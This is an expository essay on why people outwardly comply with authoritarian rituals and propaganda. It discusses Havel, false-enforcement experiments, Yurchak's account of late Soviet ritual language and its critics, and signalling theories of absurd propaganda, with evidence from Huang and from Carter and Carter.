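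These conditions for starting a cascade matter less for a country like Czechoslovakia, where the party could use police and purges to start one. A more relevant property of the model is that once everyone is enforcing the norm, nobody has a reason to stop alone, even if everyone can see everyone else. A government might therefore need a great deal of violence to establish a ritual and much less to maintain it. This is an extrapolation, because the simulation contains no government.

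The model supports Havel's claim that disbelievers can keep one another obedient, but it gives less support to his view that a greengrocer's open refusal threatens the system. In one version, Centola and colleagues added as many resolute opponents as there were true believers. These opponents always acted on their real beliefs, whatever the pressure, but they couldn't stop the cascade.

The researchers also let people who had enforced the norm for a long time come to believe in it. This made the norm collapse rather than strengthening it, and two-thirds of the population ended up refusing to comply. The converts no longer had anything to hide, so they stopped pressing their neighbours, and people who still disbelieved found it safe to defy the norm. If real societies worked like this, a government would have some reason to prefer insecure hypocrites to mild believers. But the result depends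 on the assumption that the converts enforce only out of insecurity, and a government that pays people to enforce its rules would not have the same problem.

Centola and colleagues do not claim that their model is realistic. They concede that a simulation may be as much a fairy tale as Andersen's, though more logically consistent, and they knew of no empirical study that clearly favoured their mechanism over the alternatives.

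### Wine with vinegar and an essay without meaning

Two of the same researchers then tested the mechanism on students. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, who had asked people to compare the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. About three-quarters of Asch's participants went along with the others at least once. The new experiments also gave those who conformed a chance to criticise someone who had not.

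In the first experiment, 52 undergraduates sat at computers in groups of six and tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. All three came from the same bottle, but the researchers had added vinegar to cup C. Each student saw ratings from four other tasters, simulated by the computer, who praised A and ranked B below even C. After the student gave a rating, a sixth taster, also simulated, disagreed with the group and rated A and B equally. Finally, everyone graded everyone else's ability to judge wine. Half the students believed the group would see their grades, and the others believed the grades were anonymous.

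Of the 51 students whose data survived a computer crash, 27 went along with the group and rated B below the identical A. These students graded the dissenter above the tasters who had agreed with the group when grading in private, but below them when grading in public. Students who had not gone along with the group favoured the dissenter in both conditions. So the students who criticised the dissenter seem to have done so because they had an audience.

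However, some of the 27 may not have been conforming. Eleven students rated B above A, although the wine was the same and the group had said A was better, so impressions evidently varied a good deal. Some of those who preferred A presumably did so by chance. The comparison between public and private grades rests on a few dozen students, but it is stronger evidence, because chance differences in taste would not by themselves make people harsher in front of an audience.

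The researchers repeated the test with 76 students and a deliberately meaningless essay, which they attributed to a distinguished Harvard philosopher. Sixteen students graded it privately and gave it an average grade between a C and a D. The other 60 graded it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, and gave it about a B minus on average. Those who had praised the essay in public then rated the one critical reader lower than the other readers if the group could see the ratings, but about the same if the ratings were private.

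In a further experiment, 45 students guessed how somebody who had publicly praised the essay privately rated it. If he had also given a critic of the essay a low grade, they guessed 7.73 out of 10. If he had graded the critic and a fellow admirer equally, they guessed 6.31. Criticising the critic made him look more sincere, even though the essay was nonsense.

Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, doubted that audiences are usually so trusting. Their paper opens with a memoir of China's Cultural Revolution, in which Maoists compare the members of an official advisory body to radishes, red on the outside but white inside. The researchers had 509 Americans read about six students who publicly opposed a ban on alcohol at their college, although a secret questionnaire had shown that two of them favoured it. One of the two had already been exposed by accident and hinted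 that he could name the other.

When an administrator asked a student to evaluate the others, criticising the exposed dissenter made the student look more sincere. Readers rated the likelihood that he secretly favoured the ban at 4.62 out of 10 if he criticised the dissenter and 6.74 if he criticised no one. But when a student suddenly attacked the dissenter without being asked, readers rated the likelihood at 6.02, compared with an average of 3.83 for four students who had kept quiet. Volunteering to punish someone may be a poor way to hide one's doubts when everyone is looking for hypocrites.

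This helps explain why a government might organise its denunciations. If the greengrocer's colleagues run into him in the street, they can ignore him without attracting attention, and anyone who insulted him might seem to be trying too hard. But if a manager calls a meeting and asks each of them in turn what they think of his conduct, silence becomes suspicious and criticism becomes the safe choice. The authorities can use such meetings to get people to enforce rules that most would not have enforced on their own.

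### From the student laboratory to a police state

The students in the wine and essay experiments were strangers at computers who had little reason to think they would meet again. They lost nothing by giving a low grade, and it harmed nobody because the dissenter did not exist. An official in Czechoslovakia, by contrast, could be deciding whether somebody's daughter went to university.

Such stakes could make false enforcement either more or less common. Willer and colleagues suspect that it would be more common in groups whose approval people need, but they also expect it to become rarer when enforcement is hard on the enforcer. In a police state people need approval badly, and many would also feel terrible about ruining a colleague. The experiments suggest that some people will publicly criticise a dissenter just for a stranger's good opinion, but they are little help in estimating how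 many would do it to someone they knew.

In a small pilot study, the researchers had the simulated tasters praise the wine with vinegar and mark down the good one, and the 18 participants ignored them. Willer and colleagues infer that people may need some uncertainty about a norm to conform to it, unless the pressure to conform is intense. Syrians repeated the claim that Assad was the premier pharmacist, which was at least as implausible as praise for vinegar, presumably because they faced the threat of prison and the participants did not.

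The motives may also differ. The students seem to have wanted to appear sincere, while the official who transfers the greengrocer mainly has to appear reliable, and his superiors may not care what he believes. His orders and salary explain most of what he does. The theory of false enforcement is more useful for explaining why colleagues and neighbours join in when it is not their job.

### Objections to Havel

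Havel can seem to blame the weak for their own subjection. He writes that people can be forced to live within a lie only because they are capable of living that way, and he connects this with the reluctance of people in consumer societies to give up material comforts for their integrity. The greengrocer might reasonably resent this, because he did not design the system, gets very little out of it, and the comforts he is protecting include his children's education.

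Havel replies in advance that responsibility depends on position. The greengrocer has little power and is only slightly involved, whereas the prime minister is involved much more deeply. Havel therefore doesn't treat them as equally guilty, but he also says that nobody is completely innocent, and it is not obvious why a frightened shopkeeper couldn't be. A better reply is that contributing to something is different from being to blame for it. A driver in a traffic jam makes it longer, but he isn't to blame for it if there is only one road into town. Havel's explanation of obedience requires only that the greengrocer contributes, so one can accept it and still think him blameless. The same is true of Wedeen's claim about complicity.

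Havel also seems inconsistent in treating the greengrocer's sign as a minor offence but his refusal to display it as a threat to the entire system. He could answer that one more sign in a street full of them makes no visible difference, while an open refusal stands out. It does stand out, but it may still have no effect, as the signatories of Charter 77 discovered. So Havel is asking the greengrocer to risk his job and his children's prospects for something that will probably change nothing. Havel might accept this, because he thought that living within the truth also restored a person's identity and dignity, whatever its political effect.

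Another objection is that Havel assumes everyone already has a truth to live by. He believed that every person naturally longs for dignity and moral integrity. But his greengrocer is indifferent to the slogan and may have no hidden opinion about the unity of the workers. Other people half believed the official ideology, or liked socialism and despised the local officials. A committed communist with the same poster in his window wasn't living within a lie. The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who studied the last Soviet generation, argues that a simple division between truth and lie misses the way many people dealt with official language.

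Havel's defenders can say the greengrocer needs no rival doctrine. He only has to know that he would never have put up the poster of his own accord, and that an election with one approved list gives him no choice. Living within the truth then means he stops saying and doing things he doesn't mean, which someone with no settled political views can do.

This makes the idea more plausible, but it weakens Havel's case that refusals are dangerous. If the neighbours share only a mild dislike of pretending with the greengrocer, there is less reason to expect them to rally to him when he stops. Some might well resent him. Havel observed that people who have grown comfortable with the rituals can come to see anyone who stays out of them as arrogant, and the refusal as an attack on themselves.

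## Soviet ritual language: repeating the form without asserting the content

Havel noticed that the greengrocer's poster served a purpose that had little to do with its words, yet he still called displaying it living within a lie. Alexei Yurchak, an anthropologist who worked as a scientist in Leningrad in the 1980s, thinks "lie" is the wrong word for what people in the Soviet Union usually did with official language. In *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005), he argues that people who voted for a resolution they had hardly listened to were neither endorsing it nor pretending to.

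### What a sentence states and what saying it does

Yurchak takes his main terms from the philosopher J. L. Austin. Austin used "constative" for utterances that mainly state something, such as "The shop is closed", which is true or false, and "performative" for utterances that mainly do something. A registrar who says "I pronounce you married" marries the couple by saying so, rather than describing them. If she has no licence, her words fail, but they aren't false. If she privately thinks the marriage is a mistake, she still marries the couple, and nobody would accuse her of lying.

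Yurchak treats the constative and the performative as two sides of an utterance, either of which can matter more. He argues that in the decades after Stalin, the performative side of official Soviet language became much more important than the constative, a change he calls the performative shift. People had to reproduce the right form of words in the right setting, but in most settings they could ignore what the words literally meant.

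### How the official language became fixed

Yurchak calls the language of editorials, slogans and party speeches "authoritative discourse", a term from the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, who used it for language that other people may quote, praise or interpret but not change. On Yurchak's account, Stalin had stood outside this language and could rule on whether a formulation was correct. After he died in 1953, nobody had that authority. An official writing a speech was presumably safest reusing sentences that had already appeared in print.

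The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books in 2006, says that as a result, writers moved whole blocks of text from one document to another and paired particular nouns with their own correct adjectives. Masha, a schoolgirl on a Komsomol (Communist youth league) committee in Kaliningrad in the mid-1980s, loved this language and became very good at it. She told Yurchak that she often couldn't have explained in her own words what she had written.

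The date when Soviet official language became formulaic is open to dispute. Petrov (2021), in *The rule of reality and the reality of the rule*, quotes the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who wrote in 1958, only five years after Stalin's death, that Soviet Marxism always attached the same adjectives to the same nouns, and that its statements were to be performed "like a ritual". Either the language became formulaic very quickly after Stalin died, or it already was while he was alive.

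Petrov argues more generally that Yurchak misrepresents Stalin's time, partly because he misreads the French philosopher Claude Lefort. Yurchak places the contradiction in Soviet ideology between what the party proclaimed and how it actually ruled, and thinks that Stalin's authority kept it hidden. Petrov finds it within the official language. Roughly, the party used that language to present its policy as required by the facts, while also prescribing what the facts had to be. For example, Stalin once declared that the nature of Soviet power ruled out any exploitation of the peasantry by the state. Petrov points out that no evidence could have counted against this claim, although it looks factual.

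If Petrov is right, the role of literal truth in official language was already odd under Stalin, and Yurchak contrasts the two periods too sharply. The objection is less of a problem for Yurchak's description of the 1970s and 1980s, which Petrov considers very insightful.

### Raising a hand at a Komsomol meeting

Suppose thirty young engineers at a Leningrad institute attend a Komsomol meeting in 1979. The secretary reads out a resolution welcoming the decisions of the latest party congress and asks who supports it. All thirty raise their hands, including one who has been reading a novel under the table.

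In the constative sense, his raised hand means that he supports the resolution. He didn't hear it, so the statement is false or at best empty. But according to Yurchak, the secretary's question had little to do with the text. It was about whether the people present understood that they had to carry out the ritual, and the man with the novel fully understood this.

On the performative side, the show of hands passes the resolution and lets the secretary report to the district committee that the institute's Komsomol is in order. It also keeps the engineers in good standing as members, so they can go back to their experiments, their chess club or a friend's kitchen. In an interview with Radio Svoboda, published in English as *The present moral catastrophe, the USSR, and Putin* (Yurchak 2023), Yurchak said that voting let people take part in "the life that made sense to them", much of which the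 state did not fully control.

Komsomol secretaries knew this and often appealed to friendship when they needed people to turn up. If everyone came and voted, they could all have a quiet life. A person who refused therefore made trouble for his friends as well as for the party. One of Yurchak's informants, a man born in 1958, remembered a colleague at a publishing house who refused on moral principle to pay his Komsomol dues. The informant thought the refusal was silly and "could actually cause problems for others".

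Unlike the students who marked down a dissenting wine taster, he does not seem to have been trying to look sincere. He minded the refusal because it endangered an arrangement that suited everyone. This might be a more common reason for disbelievers to pressure one another, since it applies even when nobody cares what others believe.

The few enthusiasts who insisted on the literal content of the official language were also unpopular. Officially every Komsomol officer was an activist, but in ordinary speech the word came to mean only these enthusiasts. Most members thought of themselves as "normal people", neither activists nor dissidents.

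Yurchak saw how much the right wording could make possible when he managed the band AVIA from 1987. Its performers marched in columns and shouted slogans with such enthusiasm that audiences couldn't tell whether they were for or against the Soviet Union. In *Interview with Alexei Yurchak*, he told the architectural historian Andres Kurg that local Komsomol committees wrote reports describing the concerts as "Komsomol youth work". On paper the committees organised the tours, but the band arranged everything itself, earned a living from its concerts and performed in several Western European countries, almost free of state control. This was during perestroika, Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms of the late 1980s, so it is a poor guide to what a committee could have got away with in 1975.

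### Living inside the system and outside its terms

Yurchak calls the way of life that grew up around these rituals living *vnye*. The Russian word means "outside", but he uses it for being both inside and outside official language, without simply supporting or opposing it. People living *vnye* went to the meetings, accepted the subsidised housing and education, and used the time and standing this gave them for purposes the party had not set. Some, like the theoretical physicists in the research town of Dubna, did this with generous state support. Others gave up professional careers to work as watchmen or street-sweepers, which left them more time for their own interests.

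Yurchak says that Soviet institutions "enabled" much of this. Fitzpatrick, writing in the London Review of Books, thought the word too strong and pointed out that one institution often encouraged what another discouraged. For example, the state jammed some foreign radio stations while its factories made more and more of the shortwave sets that could receive them, though that could have been bad coordination. She also thought it reasonable to regard dropping out of a career to sweep streets as a kind of resistance, even if the street-sweeper did not see it that way.

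The fixed form also left room for sincere attachment to socialism. Because a raised hand did not mean agreement with every sentence, a person could laugh at a speech by the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and still care about free hospitals, with less pressure to conclude that he opposed the whole system. Igor, a provincial Komsomol organiser in the late 1970s, despised the organisation's "tedious formalism" but valued its concern for the common good. Both his parents were doctors, and he thought the government's basic purpose was to look after people.

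The best evidence of this kind was written at the time. In the 1970s a young man from Yakutsk, in Siberia, wrote letters to a friend in Leningrad. He had won several mathematics competitions, was active in the Komsomol, and read Marx and Lenin with more interest than most of his contemporaries. He also bought recordings of King Crimson and Pink Floyd on the black market. He complained that party bosses didn't understand communism properly, and he argued that the best Western rock was directly linked to the communist dream. In 1985 an official document listed Pink Floyd among ideologically harmful groups, for "distortion of Soviet foreign policy".

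Yurchak concedes that this letter-writer may not have been typical. But both the letter-writer and Igor found official language empty and still accepted a good part of what the state stood for, so laughing at the slogans did not necessarily make someone an opponent of the regime.

### Were people pretending?

Yurchak argues mainly against the idea that Soviet citizens had a true private self behind a false public mask. He finds this idea in Western scholarship shaped by the Cold War and in Russian accounts written after 1991, and he traces it to the dissident thought of the 1970s. He also cites Havel's "living in truth" as an example of a grand story of emancipation that does not fit what these citizens were doing. Wedeen's phrase acting "as if" seems open to a similar objection, because saying that someone behaves as though he revered the president assumes that the behaviour would normally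 express reverence.

In the 2023 interview, Yurchak compares the rituals to a visit to a friend who has been seriously ill. You don't tell him he looks terrible. You are speaking to support him and keep the friendship going, so you aren't hiding the truth from him. People also behave differently with their managers, mothers and old friends, and there may be no reason to call one of these versions the real person and the others masks.

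This is a good argument against describing the engineers' meeting as "pretending" in the usual sense of trying to make somebody believe something false. Nobody there was fooled. The secretary knew that the man with the novel hadn't listened, and she may not have listened much herself.

But the comparison with ordinary politeness has a limit. Someone who begins a letter with "Dear Sir" can admit that the recipient isn't dear to him, but the engineer could hardly have stood up and said that the resolution meant nothing and they were voting for it so that they could go home, even though everyone in the room knew it. People outside the room would read that the vote had been unanimous. *Socialist in Form, Indeterminate in Content* (Platt and Nathans, 2011), a critique of Yurchak's book, quotes the Soviet sociologist Iurii Levada's recollection that "no one was supposed to know that somebody disagreed".

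They also discuss Natalia Baranskaia's 1969 story "A Week Like Any Other", which suggests that a person could play with the official language but not contradict it. Its heroine, Ol'ga, works in a laboratory and has two small children. When her colleagues argue about a survey on the birth rate, she declares that she had her children "purely out of considerations of state". The journal *Novyi mir* printed this joke, but the editors cut a longer scene in which Ol'ga tells the instructor of a political seminar, in earnest, that an overloaded mother is a contradiction in Soviet society, and asks to be excused from political education. That scene appeared only in 1989.

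So the truth of the ritual language was not at issue as long as nobody raised the question, and people had good reason not to. This claim is narrower than Yurchak's but fits his evidence about as well.

Yurchak's position is also closer to Havel's than it first appears. He thinks a Russian who tells a pollster today that he supports the war in Ukraine most likely means that he wants the authorities to leave him alone so that he can do what matters to him. In Yurchak's view, people who voted yes at Komsomol meetings meant the same thing. Havel's greengrocer told his superiors almost exactly this by putting up the poster.

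Havel and Yurchak's "normal people" differ over what the arrangement does to a person. Havel thought the greengrocer lost his dignity by complying, and that a man who refused was recovering something true. The normal people thought they were getting a worthwhile life in exchange for a formality, which a man who refused had mistaken for a statement. Havel and the normal people were quite possibly describing the same arrangement, and how a person saw it may have depended on what he wanted to do with his life. A physicist at Dubna could vote and then get on with his physics, but the formality would presumably have affected the work of a historian who wanted to write honestly about Stalin.

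### People who know better and do it anyway

The German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk and Žižek, whom Wedeen cites on ironic distance, describe a different kind of person, who knows that the official claim is false but acts on it anyway. Sloterdijk's modern cynic has already seen through ideology, whereas an older Marxist view held that ideology works because people don't see through it, so exposing it should free them. In *Critique of Cynical Reason* (1983), Sloterdijk calls cynicism "enlightened false consciousness" and describes a man who is a cynical functionary at the office and a sensitive soul at home.

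Žižek argued that the Soviet regime actually wanted its subjects to be cynical, and that nothing would have been more catastrophic for it than their taking its ideology seriously. For example, a citizen who believed that the workers should rule might have asked why they did not.

On Havel's view, exposing the lie should matter, because the greengrocer has a suppressed wish to live differently. Exposure changes nothing for the cynic whom Sloterdijk and Žižek describe, because he already knows the claim is false. Yurchak rejects their assumption that a person who performs the ritual is upholding a false claim, since he thinks that person is hardly claiming anything. He says that Žižek influenced him, but he distrusted Žižek's sweeping generalisations and anecdotal evidence and wanted to do fieldwork.

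Some critics think Yurchak described cynics without recognising them. In *Intelligentsia and cynicism*, Lipovetsky argues that living *vnye* was itself cynicism in Sloterdijk's sense, because members of the Soviet intelligentsia saw themselves as the system's critics and main victims while enjoying privileges that depended on the authorities. He does not claim that all Soviet people were cynics, and he later allows that living *vnye* offered an alternative to the cynicism of those in power.

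Yurchak told Kurg that people's distance from politics was neither apathy nor cynicism, because they had to work constantly to keep it. That doesn't quite answer Lipovetsky, since a cynic can work hard too. The letters from Yakutsk are a better answer, because it is hard to see what a cynic would have gained by defending communism at length in private letters to a friend. A Komsomol secretary who learned the phrases to get promoted fits Lipovetsky's description much better, and there were surely people of both kinds.

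### Whose Soviet Union was it?

Yurchak knew that the Soviet collapse had changed people's memories. During the 1990s, many came to recall a quiet alienation from the state as active opposition. He therefore looked for letters and diaries from the Soviet period, advertising for them in newspapers in St Petersburg, Moscow and six provincial cities. Most people who replied were well educated and in their thirties and forties.

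Platt and Nathans object that Yurchak was less careful with later testimony that suited his argument. A woman he calls Inna, born in 1958, told him that until about 1986 she and her friends didn't watch television, listen to the radio or read newspapers, and never talked about dissidents because it was "not interesting". He accepts this more or less as she told it. He also cites a woman who told the anthropologist Nancy Ries in 1985 that the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov "doesn't exist for us". Yurchak writes that she spoke with sincerity and passion, but Ries had written that she spoke "smugly".

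The change of wording matters because Yurchak uses the remark as evidence that dissidents were irrelevant to normal people. Another informant said that listening to a dissenting fellow student filled her with repulsion, but people aren't usually repelled by what is irrelevant to them. Platt and Nathans suspect that normal people had to make an effort not to think about dissidents, and that the state helped by exiling Sakharov to Gorky in 1980.

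Platt and Nathans suggest that late Soviet citizens had an "imaginary private sphere". The party still claimed the right to regulate every part of life, but its institutions generally stepped in only when they saw a political or social threat. People pursued their own projects "as if" they had the independence of private life, and avoided noticing that some had political implications. If this is right, they were acting "as if" after all, though the pretence concerned their own hobbies and friendships more than the party's slogans. Yurchak came fairly close to this view when he later told Kurg that keeping away from politics took constant effort and was itself a kind of politics.

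Fitzpatrick's broadest criticism was that Yurchak treated language as the only reality. In a letter to the London Review of Books, Yurchak replied that his book argued the opposite. He said there was a real world that official language could not fully describe, which was why so much could change in that world without people noticing. He added that he wanted to explain why the Soviet collapse was unexpected, not what caused it. Platt and Nathans largely side with him on language but point out that conditions that made the collapse possible must be at least part of its explanation.

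Kormina (2015), in *A Review of Alexei Yurchak, Eto bylo navsegda, poka ne konchilos*, observes that although Yurchak's book presents itself as the story of the last Soviet generation, its main character is a Leningrader with an engineering degree who uses the Komsomol to get ahead. Such a man got more out of the ritual than many others did, such as a farm worker who raised her hand at a meeting but had no physics laboratory or rock club to go back to.

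Yurchak said in 2023 that he never meant to portray the average Soviet person and finds the idea absurd. He was looking for changes inside the system, and a few revealing cases may be enough to show those, so this is a fair defence of the book. But in a 2022 interview with Meduza, *‘It’s impossible for the system not to change’*, he said that most Soviet people lived *vnye* to some degree. Letters from well-educated city people can't establish that claim about the average Soviet person.

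### Why finding propaganda crude did not protect Russians

Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, interviewed Yurchak after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The interviewer said that many Russians had thought state propaganda too crude to work before the invasion, and asked why the old Soviet habit of living *vnye* had not protected them. Yurchak answered that *vnye* should not be confused with escapism or inner emigration. He said that Soviet people had studied in the schools, worked in the enterprises and taken part in the rituals. Many had shared official values such as contempt for money, and people could find a slogan empty and still be thoroughly Soviet.

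He also told Meduza that most people who seem to support the present Russian authorities do so because they think the authorities are impossible to remove, not because they are committed to the regime's values. He was speaking as a commentator, not reporting his own fieldwork. But a viewer who laughs at the evening news can be as sure that the authorities will stay as one who believes it, so someone could reject every particular message and still do nothing.

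Yurchak thinks that today's propaganda, unlike the Soviet kind, doesn't offer one coherent picture. After a Malaysian airliner was shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Russian media put out many conflicting accounts of what had happened. In his view, they were meant to leave people feeling that nobody could ever find out. Even someone who rejected all the accounts as crude could easily have come away with that feeling.

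## Unbelievable propaganda as a display of strength

A Russian who laughs at the evening news can still learn from it that the authorities broadcast whatever they like and nobody stops them. Many Chinese viewers dislike and mock a similar programme, *Xinwen Lianbo*, but state television still broadcasts it to the whole country at seven o'clock every evening.

The political scientist Haifeng Huang (2015) argued in *Propaganda as Signaling* that authoritarian governments often produce propaganda to show that they are strong enough to keep order, and that this can work even if the propaganda convinces no one of their merits. Wedeen had made a similar argument about Syria's rallies, and Huang generalized it so that researchers could test it in other countries.

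He calls crude, heavy-handed messages "hard propaganda" and subtler ones, such as a credible-looking news item or an engaging film, "soft propaganda". Whether a message is hard or soft depends on the audience, since a slogan that stirred people in 1950 might seem crude to their grandchildren.

### When a display is informative

People often can't tell how strong their government is. The police may be loyal or close to mutiny, and officials will call them loyal either way. Huang compares hard propaganda to "burning money", as when a candidate in a democracy pays for expensive advertisements that contain little new information but show voters that the candidate has plenty of money.

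Unbelievable propaganda can demonstrate strength only if a weak government would not produce it too. Suppose that any government gains 4 units from being thought strong, and that a strong government loses 2 units by producing such propaganda while a weak one loses 6, counting money, effort and risk.

| | Strong government | Weak government |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being thought strong | 4 | 4 |
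| Cost of the display | 2 | 6 |
| Net result | +2 | −2 |

The strong government gains by putting on the display and the weak one would lose, so only the strong one does it. Onlookers who understand this can conclude that a government with a display is strong. In general, the display is informative if

cost to a strong government < value of being thought strong < cost to a weak government.

Economists call this outcome a separating equilibrium, because the two kinds of government behave differently and people can tell them apart.

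The numbers are invented, but changing them shows how the signal could fail. If cheap printing cut the weak government's cost to 3, it would gain 1 by copying the display, and the display would no longer distinguish strong governments from weak ones. The same would happen if being thought strong became worth 7, as it might to a government that expects an uprising. If being thought strong were worth only 1, neither government would put on the display. A government whose strength nobody doubts may be in this position.

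In practice, some weak governments would probably manage a display too. Suppose people think their government is as likely to be strong as weak, and that every strong government puts on the display but only a quarter of weak ones do. Seeing the display should then raise their confidence that their government is strong from 50 to 80 per cent (0.5 divided by 0.625).

The calculation also gives a government a reason to continue its propaganda once it has started. If people expect strong governments to hold parades, one that cancels them looks weak, even if it only wanted to save money.

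The most important assumption is that a weak government has more to lose from the display than a strong one. Printing a poster costs both about the same, so the difference must come from how people respond. If a weak government orders a parade, half the marchers might stay home, and everybody would see the gaps. Absurd praise also annoys people, which is a bigger problem for a government that depends on its citizens' goodwill than for one with a loyal army.

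An expensive display can signal strength even if nobody takes in its content. *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), a post about Huang's article on the blog Abandoned Footnotes, borrows an example from the French historian Paul Veyne. Trajan's Column in Rome carries 184 carved scenes of the emperor's conquest of Dacia, but people on the ground can't make out anything above the first two spirals. Veyne thought the column expressed Trajan's greatness through its size and excess, much as loudspeakers in a dictatorship matter more for being everywhere than for what they broadcast.

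Huang's theory is better at explaining why propaganda is expensive and widespread than why it is absurd, since a government could presumably spend as much on believable posters. A monument can be expensive and unread without being false. Trajan's Column, for example, commemorates a conquest of Dacia that really happened.

A model by Little (2017) also explains acting "as if", but without any signal of strength. Some citizens in the model believe the propaganda. The others see through it but act as though they believed it, because they want to act in line with the believers. The government tends to choose a great deal of propaganda precisely when it is ineffective. So when people go along with official claims, this does not show that the government is using propaganda well, let alone sending a signal.

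### Why the claims might have to be absurd

In an interview about their 2023 book *Propaganda in Autocracies*, the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter said that where a ruler can rely entirely on repression, propaganda "derives its power from absurdity". They argue that when a ruler forces citizens to consume content that everyone knows to be false, he makes his capacity for repression common knowledge.

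Suppose a state newspaper reports that democracy is flourishing in a country where the opposition leader is in prison. A reader knows this is false, and knows that her neighbours know it too. Nobody contradicts the newspaper in public, so she can infer that her neighbours are as afraid to do so as she is, and they can infer the same about her. If the falsehood were plausible, she would have to wonder whether her neighbours believed it, and she could infer less from their silence.

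In Huang's theory, each person could conclude on her own that the government is strong. The Carters' theory also requires her to know that other people have reached the same conclusion. That makes it much closer to Wedeen's account of why being unbelievable made the cult of Assad powerful.

Most people know too little about other countries to recognise an absurd claim about them, so such a claim can't display a regime's strength as an absurd claim about their own country does. The theory therefore implies that harsh and mild dictatorships should differ less in their foreign coverage than in their domestic coverage. Huang (2024), in a review of the book, also titled *Propaganda in Autocracies*, called this an astute observation and said the data gave it some support. He added that poorer news organisations may simply take much of their foreign news from the same international agencies.

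The Carters' main contribution is their data, which cover more than 8 million articles from state-run newspapers in 59 countries and six languages. To measure the tone of the coverage, they counted positive and negative words near references to the government. *The Politics of Pro-regime Propaganda* (2023), a chapter of the book, compares the results with how the American channel Fox News covers Republicans. State newspapers were about as favourable to the government as Fox News is to Republicans where elections put some real constraint on the ruler, and roughly four times as favourable where elections put none.

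This pattern fits the calculation above. A ruler who needs votes lets newspapers admit some bad news so that people will trust them, but he doesn't need to be believed if he can rule without votes. However, favourable coverage isn't necessarily absurd, since a newspaper could praise a new hospital in glowing terms and be accurate.

To test whether elections cause the difference, the Carters looked at Gabon, where protests forced President Omar Bongo to concede democratic reforms around 1990. His newspapers then became less effusive, while those in China, which made no such reforms, did not. In his review, Huang objected that Bongo had by then lost control of the streets to the opposition, which could explain both the reforms and the milder newspapers. If he is right, the Carters have misidentified the cause, but the case still supports signalling theory, because Bongo's propaganda became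 milder after he became weaker.

### Does propaganda reduce protest?

The Carters also compared their newspaper data with records of actual protests. *Propaganda and Protest in Autocracies* (2021) covers over four million articles from thirty countries. When pro-government propaganda rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a protest the next day fell by 15 per cent. Half of this effect was gone after five to ten days, and little remained after a month. In *Propaganda and Protest* (2023), the corresponding chapter of their book, a surge in propaganda was associated with 10 per cent lower odds of protest the next day, and half the effect was gone after two to five days.

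These are real protests, which is a great advantage over asking people what they would do. But governments choose when to publish propaganda, and they may publish more when they expect trouble or when they feel secure. The Carters tried several statistical methods to deal with this. Huang considered the work a significant advance, although he was a little surprised that the effect appeared by the next day.

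The effect also fades faster than one would expect if people were learning how strong their government is. Somebody who concludes on Monday that the state can crush any protest has no obvious reason to doubt it by Friday, whereas people who have only been frightened do calm down within days. A seminar report by CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford University, describes the Carters' view as being that exposure to propaganda can make people less inclined to protest "by cueing fear". If that is right, each surge of propaganda reminds people more than it informs them, and a government would have to keep repeating it, as most do.

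The Carters' most striking result was that when Chinese newspapers doubled their references to "stability" or "harmony", two well-known code words for repression, the number of protests fell by half over the next week. Their method used the anniversaries of separatist movements in Tibet and Xinjiang, when the *Workers' Daily*, a national newspaper, prints such language. Few people in eastern China know those dates, so the anniversaries themselves are unlikely to have caused a drop in protests there. Huang liked the method but doubted the result, because hardly anyone reads the *Workers' Daily*, and its posts on the social network Weibo often receive no comments.

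Even if the result is correct, it concerns veiled threats. Few people dispute that a threat of repression can deter people, but it doesn't follow that absurd praise can.

### Students who sat through the lectures

*Propaganda as Signaling* tested the theory on Chinese university students, who have to take courses in ideological and political education. Only 8.0 per cent of those surveyed said they studied for these courses even somewhat actively. The others listened casually or not at all, crammed before the exams or skipped classes.

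Huang measured how much propaganda each student had absorbed by how well they remembered the courses' content. Students who remembered more were no more satisfied with China's system of government than the others. But they were more likely to believe the state was strong at maintaining social control, and less willing to take part in political dissent.

Signalling theory predicts this, but the students were not randomly assigned to pay attention. Abandoned Footnotes suggested that better students might be better at judging how strong the government is. A comment signed "HF" replied that the study had controlled for each student's overall academic standing, so it compared students of similar ability who had absorbed different amounts of the propaganda.

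That deals with ability but not with caution. Students who worry about getting into trouble may well sit through the lectures, learn the phrases and avoid dissent for that reason. They might also believe that the state is strong, since that belief is why they worry. Such students would produce the pattern Huang found even if the lectures had no effect on them.

### A poem, an attack and a gala

Huang, in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), dealt with this problem by deciding at random who saw propaganda. In April 2016, he recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowdsourcing website and sent them to an American site, where they answered questions anonymously. About three-quarters of them first received one of three messages from the state media:

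- A poem by an editor at the official news agency Xinhua, entitled "General Secretary, the Sight of Your Back and the Look of My Eyes". It idolised Xi Jinping after his visit to state media organisations, and came with a photograph of a slogan promising that state television was "absolutely loyal".
- An editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had publicly challenged Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the party. Its language resembled that of the Cultural Revolution.
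- A report that 95 per cent of overseas viewers were satisfied with state television's New Year gala, which people in China had widely ridiculed.

The control group received no message. Huang then asked all the participants what they thought of the country and its government, and whether they would join a protest. For "protest" he used "collective walk", a code that Chinese internet users understand.

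People who had seen propaganda scored 0.069 lower on willingness to protest, measured from 0 to 1. The standard error was 0.028, so the true effect is plausibly between about 0.01 and 0.12. They also had a lower opinion of the country and its government. Their combined attitude score was 0.188 lower, but it sums five questions, each scored from 0 to 1, so the average difference was a little under 0.04 per question. One of the five asked about moving abroad, which they found more attractive.

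Persuasion does not easily explain these results, because people who had come to like the government better would not have rated it lower. The experiment is therefore the best evidence so far that propaganda can deter people from protesting without improving their opinion of the government.

The experiment is weaker evidence about why willingness to protest fell. Huang attributes the drop to the government's perceived strength, but he did not ask participants afterwards how strong they thought the government was. The authorities had just closed Ren's popular microblog, so participants who read the attack on him could have taken it as a warning. The report on the gala contained no warning and lowered willingness to protest by a similar amount, 0.059, although that estimate is only marginally significant because each group was so small.

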